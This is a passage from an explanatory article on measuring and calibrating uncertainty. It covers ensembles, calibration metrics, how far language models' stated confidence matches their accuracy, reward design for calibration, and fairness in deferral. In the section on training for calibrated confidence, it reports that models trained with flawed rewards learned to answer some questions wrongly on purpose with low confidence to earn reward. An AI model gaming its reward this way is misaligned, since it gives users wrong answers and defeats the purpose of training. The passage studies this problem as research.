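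Another response is to compute the two numbers separately instead of from one formula. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training data, and the correlation fell to 0.15. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one output to predict the model's errors and another to predict how ambiguous the labels are. This greatly reduced the correlation on five datasets without harming predictions. However, the method needs information about ambiguity, such as labels from several people for the same case, and a hospital with one confirmed diagnosis per patient may have none. A low correlation also does not guarantee accurate estimates. In Wizgall and colleagues' tests, the methods that best separated the two estimates did not produce the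 most accurate ones.

A small ensemble can also limit how much uncertainty the formula labels epistemic. Suppose one of two members gives a 0% probability of cancer and the other gives 2%. The average is 1%, with a total entropy of 0.081 bits, of which the formula labels 0.071 aleatoric and only 0.010 epistemic. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove that no two-member ensemble with that total could have a larger epistemic part. In an ensemble of 100, if 99 members gave 0% and one gave 100%, the average would still be 1%, but all of the uncertainty would be epistemic.

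Large networks give confident predictions more often, so this limit affects them more. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million weights, and the epistemic share of uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest. Adding ensemble members raised that share. This limit explains only part of the drop, but lower epistemic uncertainty in a bigger model doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned what it was missing.

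Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the definition and the measure can conflict. In a medical version of the proof's example, a hidden fact determines whether younger women have a disease but has no bearing on older women, and a hospital's records all come from older women. The predicted chance that a younger woman has the disease is 50%, and mutual information counts all of that uncertainty, one bit, as epistemic. A million more records from older women would not change the prediction, although a single younger woman's diagnosis would settle it.

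Defenders of the definition usually say that "more data" means data of any suitable kind. Young replies that people don't apply the definition that way, for instance when a system automatically requests more cases of the same sort wherever epistemic uncertainty is high.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many separate ideas. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects even after choosing the best action. This definition gives variance if the loss is squared error and entropy if it is logarithmic. If the loss is 100 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm, uncertainty is the smaller of 100*p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of cancer. It peaks at 0.99 when *p* is about 1%, and is only 0.5 when *p* is 50%.

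This changes how much the disagreement between members matters. Suppose further research would establish whether a patient's probability of cancer is 90% or 10%. Both figures are far above the 1% cut-off, so the tool would report cancer either way, and the research would not lower the expected loss. If the two errors were equally bad, the same research would cut the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The entropy formula gives 0.53 bits in both cases.

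Disagreement is still useful. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that mutual information has drawbacks but keeps it because it has worked well for choosing which cases to label and for spotting unfamiliar inputs. Bickford Smith and colleagues also think it can guide data collection. These uses need only a rough ordering of cases. The formulas don't support stronger claims, such as a display telling a doctor that "53% of this uncertainty would disappear with more data."

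### Finding which inputs cause the uncertainty

A doctor can know how uncertain a model is without knowing which test result is responsible. Antorán and colleagues developed Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) to identify the source of the uncertainty. The method looks for a small change to the case that would make the model more certain, and shows that change.

CLUE needs a second model that has learned what realistic cases look like. This model compresses each case into a short code and can turn any code back into a case. CLUE starts from the patient's code and adjusts it step by step to reduce the sum of the predictor's uncertainty about the decoded case and the distance between that case and the original. If the result differs from the real patient mainly in a borderline blood marker, that marker is a likely source of the uncertainty. Searching through codes keeps the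 altered case plausible, whereas changing the inputs directly could produce an impossible combination of values that happened to make the predictor confident.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people could use such explanations to check whether a model's reasons for being uncertain match their own intuitions. A doctor might see that a blurred scan is causing the uncertainty and order another one. But CLUE will explain even a bad uncertainty estimate, and its second model is least reliable where records are scarce, which is where epistemic uncertainty should be highest. A version of the case that the model is more certain about is also not necessarily more accurate. Gillis and Trappenberg still consider explaining uncertainty a largely open area.

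### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

To check calibration, a developer needs cases that were not used in training. Suppose the cancer tool gives 60 such patients a 10% probability of cancer, and 12 of them have it. It gives another 40 a 70% probability, and 24 of them have it. The observed rates are 20% and 60%.

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here one point lies above the diagonal because the tool understates the risk (10% stated, 20% observed), and the other lies below it because the tool overstates the risk (70% stated, 60% observed). In both groups, the tool gives too high a probability to the more likely outcome.

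Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The developer groups cases with similar probabilities into bins, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = (60/100) × |0.20 − 0.10| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.10.

With more than two possible answers, ECE usually looks only at the probability of the top answer and how often that answer is right.

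The result depends on the choice of bins and on chance. If the 70% figure were exactly right, 28 of the 40 patients would have cancer on average, and a count as low as 24 would not be unusual. A count of 12 where the tool predicts 6 is harder to attribute to chance. Because ECE counts every gap as positive, even a perfectly calibrated tool will score above zero on a small test.

ECE also ignores whether the predictions are useful. Overall, 36 of the 100 patients have cancer, and a tool that gave everyone 36% would score a perfect 0. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, and lower is better. For the cancer tool it is

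(12 × 0.9² + 48 × 0.1² + 24 × 0.3² + 16 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.202.

Predicting 36% for every patient gives a worse score of 0.230. Poor calibration accounts for just 0.010 of the tool's score. If the tool gave the two groups their true rates of 20% and 60%, it would still score 0.192, because the rates aren't enough to determine whether a particular patient has cancer.

Log loss averages −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the tool gave to what happened. The cancer tool scores 0.605 and the 36% tool scores 0.653, so log loss ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. The two measures differ most over confident mistakes. If a patient has cancer, lowering her stated probability from 10% to 0.1% raises her squared error only from 0.81 to almost 1, but triples her log loss, from 2.3 to 6.9. The heavier penalty suits a problem in which missed cancers do so much harm. But a few wrongly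 recorded diagnoses could dominate the average, which is less of a danger with the Brier score.

Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

Temperature scaling would help this tool. The best temperature for these 100 patients is about 1.6, which raises predictions of 10% to 21%, lowers predictions of 70% to 63%, and cuts ECE to about 0.015. That ECE is biased in the tool's favor because the temperature was fitted to the same patients, so a fair test would need new ones.

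When a model predicts a quantity, a developer can do as Chavare did and measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the model's prediction intervals. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of these intervals so that they reach a chosen average coverage. Bhatt and colleagues describe a fuller check, which finds where each outcome falls within its predictive distribution. About a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If too many fall in the lowest and highest tenths, the distributions are too narrow.

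### Subgroups and changed conditions

Good calibration on average can hide large errors for particular groups. Suppose the tool gives 200 women a 20% probability of cancer, and 40 of them have it. The tool is perfectly calibrated for the women as a whole, and its ECE is 0. But if 160 of the women are older and 24 of these have cancer, their rate is 15%. The other 16 cases are among the 40 younger women, whose rate is 40%. The tool therefore overstates the risk for older women and reports only half the actual risk for younger women.

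The developer can make a separate diagram for each age group, but other characteristics, and combinations of characteristics, may matter too. Hullman and colleagues describe multicalibration, which repeatedly adjusts a model until it is calibrated for many overlapping groups at once. They think it requires too much data to be practical for many problems.

A tool calibrated at one hospital can also be miscalibrated at another. Suppose that 36% of patients at the first hospital have cancer and that, after recalibration, 60% of those given a 60% probability have it. A second hospital then adopts the tool, but only 10% of its patients have cancer. Even if cancer affects test results in exactly the same way at both hospitals, by Bayes' rule the patients given a 60% probability at the second have about a 23% chance of cancer, because the disease is rarer there. Bhatt and colleagues suggest collecting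 the test cases from different hospitals than the training cases, which would reveal such an error before it affected patients.

The inputs can also change, for instance when a clinic buys a new scanner. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on small photographs and tested them on ordinary photographs and on severely corrupted ones. They included BatchEnsemble, which imitates an ensemble but uses fewer resources because its members share nearly all their weights.

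| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

If the single network was overconfident throughout, as is usual, its confidence averaged about 88%, while only 56% of its answers were right. BatchEnsemble barely improved on the single network because its members were nearly identical. The deep ensemble was the best calibrated in both tests, but its ECE on corrupted photographs was still about six times the single network's on ordinary ones. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do under new conditions. Temperature scaling does not solve this problem, because its one correction is fitted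 to the familiar data.

A high estimate of epistemic uncertainty could in principle warn people that conditions have changed. Wizgall and colleagues tested this by training models on white wines and checking whether their epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen red wine got a higher value than a randomly chosen white, so 50% is no better than chance. The variational latent Gaussian process scored 98%. But most red wines are chemically far from white ones, and measuring that distance alone did equally well. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the Gaussian process fell to 53%, and the best method, a deep ensemble, reached 67%. A hospital that relied on such a warning could notice an obviously different scanner but miss a subtler change.

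### Why a small calibration error can be costly

ECE treats a ten-point gap as equally serious wherever it occurs, but an error costs nothing unless it moves the probability across the cut-off for action. With *M* as the loss from a missed cancer and *F* as the loss from a false alarm, that cut-off is *t* = *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose the tool gives a probability *p* to patients whose true rate is *q*. If *p* and *q* are on opposite sides of *t*, the extra expected loss per patient is

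(*F* + *M*) × |*q* − *t*|.

Since *t* then lies between *p* and *q*, this can't exceed (*F* + *M*) × |*q* − *p*|. The average extra loss per patient from poor calibration is at most (*F* + *M*) × ECE, provided each distinct probability has its own bin.

This limit is very loose. With losses of 100 and 1, the tool that gave patients 10% and 70% has an ECE of 0.10, so the limit is 10.1 per patient. Its actual extra loss is zero, because the stated probabilities and the true rates are all far above 1%. A tool that gives 0.5% to women whose true rate is 1.5% has an ECE of only 0.01, but it reports these women as healthy, at an expected loss of 1.5 each. Reporting cancer would have an expected loss of 0.985, so the extra loss is about 0.5 per woman.

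This limit doesn't hold when ECE is calculated with ordinary bins. Suppose the tool also gives 1.5% to an equal number of women whose true rate is 0.5%. Ten equal bins would put both groups in the 0–10% bin, where the average predicted probability and the observed rate are both 1%. ECE would be 0, although the tool would lead to the wrong action for every woman, at an average extra loss of about 0.5. A hospital that knows how much loss each kind of mistake causes can avoid this problem by applying its own cut-offs to test patients and adding up the losses.

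## Measuring uncertainty in language models

To check the cancer tool, a developer compares a probability with a diagnosis for each patient. A language model's answer often has no usable probability and can't simply be marked right or wrong. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a reply to a request for information about Barack Obama. The reply describes him as an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." One of these two claims can be right while the other is wrong, so no single probability fits the whole reply. The model could also have given his birth date as "1961" or "August 4, 1961", which a program that compares text letter by letter would treat as different answers.

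In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that these problems mostly disappear when a question has one checkable answer, as in multiple-choice tests, short factual questions and mathematics. Most published calibration figures come from such questions. They provide little evidence of how well calibrated a model is when it writes a summary or a page of medical advice, for which researchers have not agreed how to define confidence or correctness.

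### Token probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "August" has a probability of 60%, and "1961" has a probability of 90% after it, then "August 1961" has a probability of 54%. Long answers get low probabilities just because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the *T*th root of the probability of an answer with *T* tokens. Here that gives √0.54, or about 73%.

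A language model's output probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, since the model calculates them anyway. But each probability applies to a specific string of text rather than to the claim it expresses. Suppose a model gives 40% to "1961", 30% to "August 1961", 20% to "In 1961" and 10% to "1962". Its most likely answer has a probability of only 40%, although answers giving the year as 1961 have a combined probability of 90%.

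Token probabilities are also misleading when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning includes "so the answer must be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that the token probabilities of final answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 on questions that required facts from several paragraphs.

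People who use a chatbot see only its text. Some companies give developers token probabilities, but often not all of them. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nothing usable from OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models.

### Stated confidence

A simpler method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, which gets a reply such as "1961, 85%". This is called verbalized uncertainty, and it also includes phrases such as "I think". It works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the answer, though the user usually has to ask for a number.

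The confidence a model states depends on how the user words the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that it also depends on both whether anything inside the model tracks its errors and whether the model states that signal accurately. A poor confidence score doesn't show which of the two went wrong. Michael and colleagues could obtain token probabilities for three models. For those models, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which tended to be higher.

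### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers can ask a question many times and treat agreement among the answers as a measure of the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues collected 20 extra answers to each question and had another model judge which of them contradicted the original. If five did, the model's confidence in the original answer was scored as 75%.

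Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, groups a model's sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Suppose ten answers about the year a man was born are four of "1961", two of "August 4, 1961", two of "He was born in 1961", one of "1962" and one of "1955". If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 2.12 bits. If the first three wordings are grouped because they give the same year, it is 0.92 bits. The grouping depends on the question, because "1961" and "August 4, 1961" would not be equivalent answers if the question asked for his full date of birth.

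This method needs no access to the model's internals, but generating twenty extra answers takes about twenty times as much computation as generating one, and judging them adds more. A chatbot user could repeat a question in new conversations and compare the answers, though few would have the patience.

Agreement between answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If every answer is "1962", the confidence is 100% even if 1962 is wrong. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards outputs that earn a reward, may make this worse. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that it can put much of a model's probability on a single output, which could raise agreement without improving accuracy.

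### How well calibrated models are

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who tend to test models some time after release.

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. For most questions, the model had to give brief reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer was right.

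Across six sets of questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. The size and even the direction of the gap varied widely, as the results for two of the models show:

| Questions | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o confidence | o3 correct | o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Science trivia | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
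| Reading comprehension | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| Logic puzzles | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% | 76% | 52% | 54% |
| Predicting age at death | 55% | 60% | 54% | 54% |

When models judged supplied answers, "correct" means the share of those answers that were true. The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o, a chat model, which was overconfident by 50 percentage points, and easy for o3, a reasoning model, which was underconfident by 15. People also show this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

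Michael and colleagues designed the questions about age at death to isolate this effect. Each question gave the models a person's sex and current age. The models guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables gave the correct probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, where the correct figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by too little.

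The models' confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, probably because it is a noisy signal of accuracy and so stays too close to the middle of the range. The overall overconfidence of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of hard and easy questions. It also excludes every question that at least one model failed to answer in the required format, including 144 of the 230 logic puzzles.

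Reasoning models did much better than chat models at predicting age at death. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the correct probability, compared with 0.48. Chat models rounded 91% of their probabilities to a multiple of 5%, while reasoning models rounded 61%. Some of this advantage may come from memory, since three of the reasoning models appeared to use specific figures from the life tables in at least half of their answers. But the other two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never showed clear signs of this, and both still had a lower ECE than any chat model. Reasoning models did not always do well on other tasks. When judging supplied answers, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest ECE of all 11 models, with an average confidence of 96% although only 52% of the answers were true.

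Tests of newer models also give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. A guesser who always gave 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on every type of question. Five models scored worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst at 0.367.

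The two best models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the test includes only questions that several leading models failed. It measures calibration from stated confidence, using a formula that gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. When the test came out, models had calibration errors above 80% and answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports Scale AI's figures for February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a calibration error of 50% and answered 46% of questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46% and answered 34% correctly. Overconfidence would be expected on questions chosen for their difficulty because of the hard-easy effect. Mistakes in the answer key may also make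 models look more overconfident than they are. The article cites a FutureHouse investigation suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

Two papers from autumn 2026 also found problems with models' stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six laboratories stated a confidence of about 80% or more for 72% of their wrong answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether the choice was right.

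Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open mathematical problems in geometric analysis. They asked it to list 100 conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%). Letting the model choose the problems probably explains part of this gap, because it was more likely to choose problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

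The probabilities were still useful for ranking problems. When a solved problem and an unsolved one were paired at random, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use these probabilities to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

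### Whether a model's words match its confidence

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while faithfulness is how well its words match its internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from agreement among repeated answers. A model that flatly answers "1962" every time it is asked a question is faithful, because its answers are as consistent as its wording is certain, but it is badly calibrated if the year is wrong. A model that says "I'm 70% sure" about everything and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but it is not faithful if its answers are more consistent for some questions than for others.

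Yona and colleagues defined the faithfulness of a reply as

1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average is over the claims in the reply. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give a claim on the basis of its wording alone. If a model says "He was born in 1961" without a hedge, decisiveness is 1. If half of its repeated answers contradict that year, confidence is 0.5, and so is faithfulness.

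A 2024 study tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions. Its summary score gave equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When instructed to express uncertainty, they hedged some answers, but the hedges had little connection to how consistent the answers were. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70, but with the same instructions it scored only 0.59 on the other set of questions. Adding worked examples to the instructions lowered the 0.70 to 0.53.

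This test is based on how a person would interpret hedges. A model could use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, and a reader could in principle learn what level of confidence it indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked whether this average differed between phrases and stayed the same across tasks.

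The phrases differed very little in average confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of these averages within a task was about 8% of their mean. If the mean were 80% confidence, a phrase's average would typically differ from it by about 6 percentage points. The confidence associated with a phrase also changed between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, the typical error was 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on a different one.

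Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across tasks, but largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers can therefore infer something about these models' confidence from whether they hedge, but much less from whether they choose "probably" or "possibly". The study covered only final answers with at most one hedge per sentence, so models may express uncertainty more precisely in longer explanations.

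### Training for calibrated confidence

Ordinary training does little to encourage models to report uncertainty. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know." Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks score answers the same way.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and a confidence score *q*, and rewards it with

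*z* − (*q* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, which is the most possible. More generally, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right is *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

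The correctness term is essential because a model rewarded on the Brier score alone could score perfectly by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence. A combined reward can have the same flaw. If the Brier penalty counted double, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid the problem. In their experiments, models trained with flawed rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly with low confidence.

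RLCR worked well on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. On these questions, ECE was 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement, but the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered ECE on the familiar questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

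One obstacle to teaching calibration through reinforcement learning is that models start with a narrow range of confidence scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states 20% confidence gets little chance to learn when 20% is right. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

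Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage in which the model first learns from examples with a wide range of confidence scores. They had the model answer each question 50 times, and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was correct, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model got 30 of the 50 right, the target was 80% for a correct answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then selected equal numbers of examples for each target value.

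This stage improved all five reinforcement-learning methods tested on Qwen3-8B, another small model. On general questions unlike the mathematics problems used in training, ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without the stage and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. Accuracy also rose slightly. *RL-ARC* (2026) changes the reward so that it also covers the confidence a model states during its reasoning. These experiments have not yet shown that a model trained on one kind of question will give well-calibrated confidence scores on very different ones, which a general-purpose chatbot would need to do.

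## Using uncertainty to find and avoid unequal errors

A model can be well calibrated on average and still make many more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Bhatt and colleagues propose using uncertainty to find and reduce these differences. They link two common biases in data to uncertainty, treating measurement bias as aleatoric and representation bias as epistemic. Measurement bias arises when a recorded value is a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted to measure, and representation bias arises when the records include too few of the people the model will serve.

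### Errors in what the records measure

Suppose one clinic asks every woman whether breast cancer runs in her family, while another asks only some women and records "no" for the rest. A "no" from the second clinic is weaker evidence. A model that treats both clinics' records as equally reliable will be overconfident about the second clinic's patients. The remedy is a noise model that reflects how reliable each measurement is.

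Records of who belongs to which group can also be wrong. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a hospital records the wrong group for 10% of the people in each. If the tool labels one group high-risk 20 percentage points more often than the other, the gap calculated from the records will be only 16 points. Anyone who knows the 10% error rate can correct the gap, provided the mistakes depend only on a person's true group. But if the hospital never recorded the groups, auditors who have to guess them from other data generally can't determine the true gap.

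Bhatt and colleagues' main example of noise in the outcome is an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

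Calling this aleatoric uncertainty is misleading. Noise scatters recorded values around the right one, and a model can express that scatter as a wider predictive distribution, but here the recorded costs were accurate and the predictions were good. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the algorithm was well calibrated across races, but for the wrong quantity. No estimate of uncertainty about costs could have revealed that problem. The members of an ensemble trained on the same costs could have agreed perfectly, and training on more patients would not have helped.

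Obermeyer and colleagues needed a separate measure of health to find the bias. They then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, but 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, predicting an outcome that combined cost and health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

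A team can look for this error before it builds a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible outcomes to predict by group. It identified the least biased outcome in the health-cost data from a sample of 1,024 patients. However, it can only choose among recorded outcomes.

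### Finding who is missing

Uncertainty estimates are more useful against representation bias, because epistemic uncertainty tends to be higher for groups with few records. Bhatt and colleagues suggest starting with a validation set (cases kept out of training) that matches the people the model will serve. A random sample of the training records would underrepresent the same groups. Suppose women under 40 make up 2% of the cancer tool's training records but 15% of the hospital's patients. The team collects 1,000 new cases, 150 of them from women under 40, and calculates epistemic uncertainty for each case, for example by measuring disagreement within an ensemble. If the average is 0.03 bits for older women and 0.20 bits for younger women, the overall average is only about 0.06 bits, so the team has to compare the groups to notice the problem.

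The team next compares the training and validation sets to see who is missing. It might find that the training records include almost no young women with a family history of cancer, and collect more records from this group. It then retrains the tool and repeats the comparison. Once the tool is in use, software can keep tracking epistemic uncertainty and alert staff if patients start to differ from those in the training records.

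A team can run this audit before it knows who has cancer, because a model's uncertainty depends only on the patients' characteristics. But the audit can't show how often the tool is wrong, which is hard to measure in small groups. If the tool is right about 26 of 40 younger women, or 65%, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 80%. Dividing the women further, by ethnicity or family history, makes the estimates even less precise. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers typically check fairness only for coarse groups, which can hide differences within them.

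Low epistemic uncertainty doesn't prove that the tool works well for a group either. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be undiagnosed. If every member of an ensemble learns the same shortcut, comparing epistemic uncertainty will miss this group, and the team will need correct diagnoses to find it.

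### Whether deferral makes decisions fairer

A hospital that can't collect more data might defer a model's uncertain cases to a doctor. The patients whose predictions are least certain would then get the most human attention, which sounds fair.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resampled versions of the same records and measured how often two of them agreed about a person. For nearly a quarter of the people in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, two models agreed only about half the time, so a court using any one model would have received an almost random prediction for them. Declining to make predictions for such people made the remaining predictions more accurate. Once Cooper and colleagues accounted for this arbitrariness, models treated groups nearly equally on most standard fairness datasets, even without methods designed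 to make them fairer. In one dataset, though, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women, so men would more often be left without a prediction.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that a model should hand a case to a person when the person is likely to do better, not simply when the model is unsure. If a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. It should also defer less often for a group the doctor is biased against. In experiments, systems trained this way were more accurate, fairer or both, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. However, the decision-makers were simulated, and a hospital would need data on how its real doctors perform for each group.

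Jones and colleagues found that the usual practice of having a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen accuracy gaps between groups. They tested it on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. Average accuracy on the cases the models still answered rose in all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or became less accurate. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. When models identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the models abstained more, because their most confident answers about that group were often wrong.

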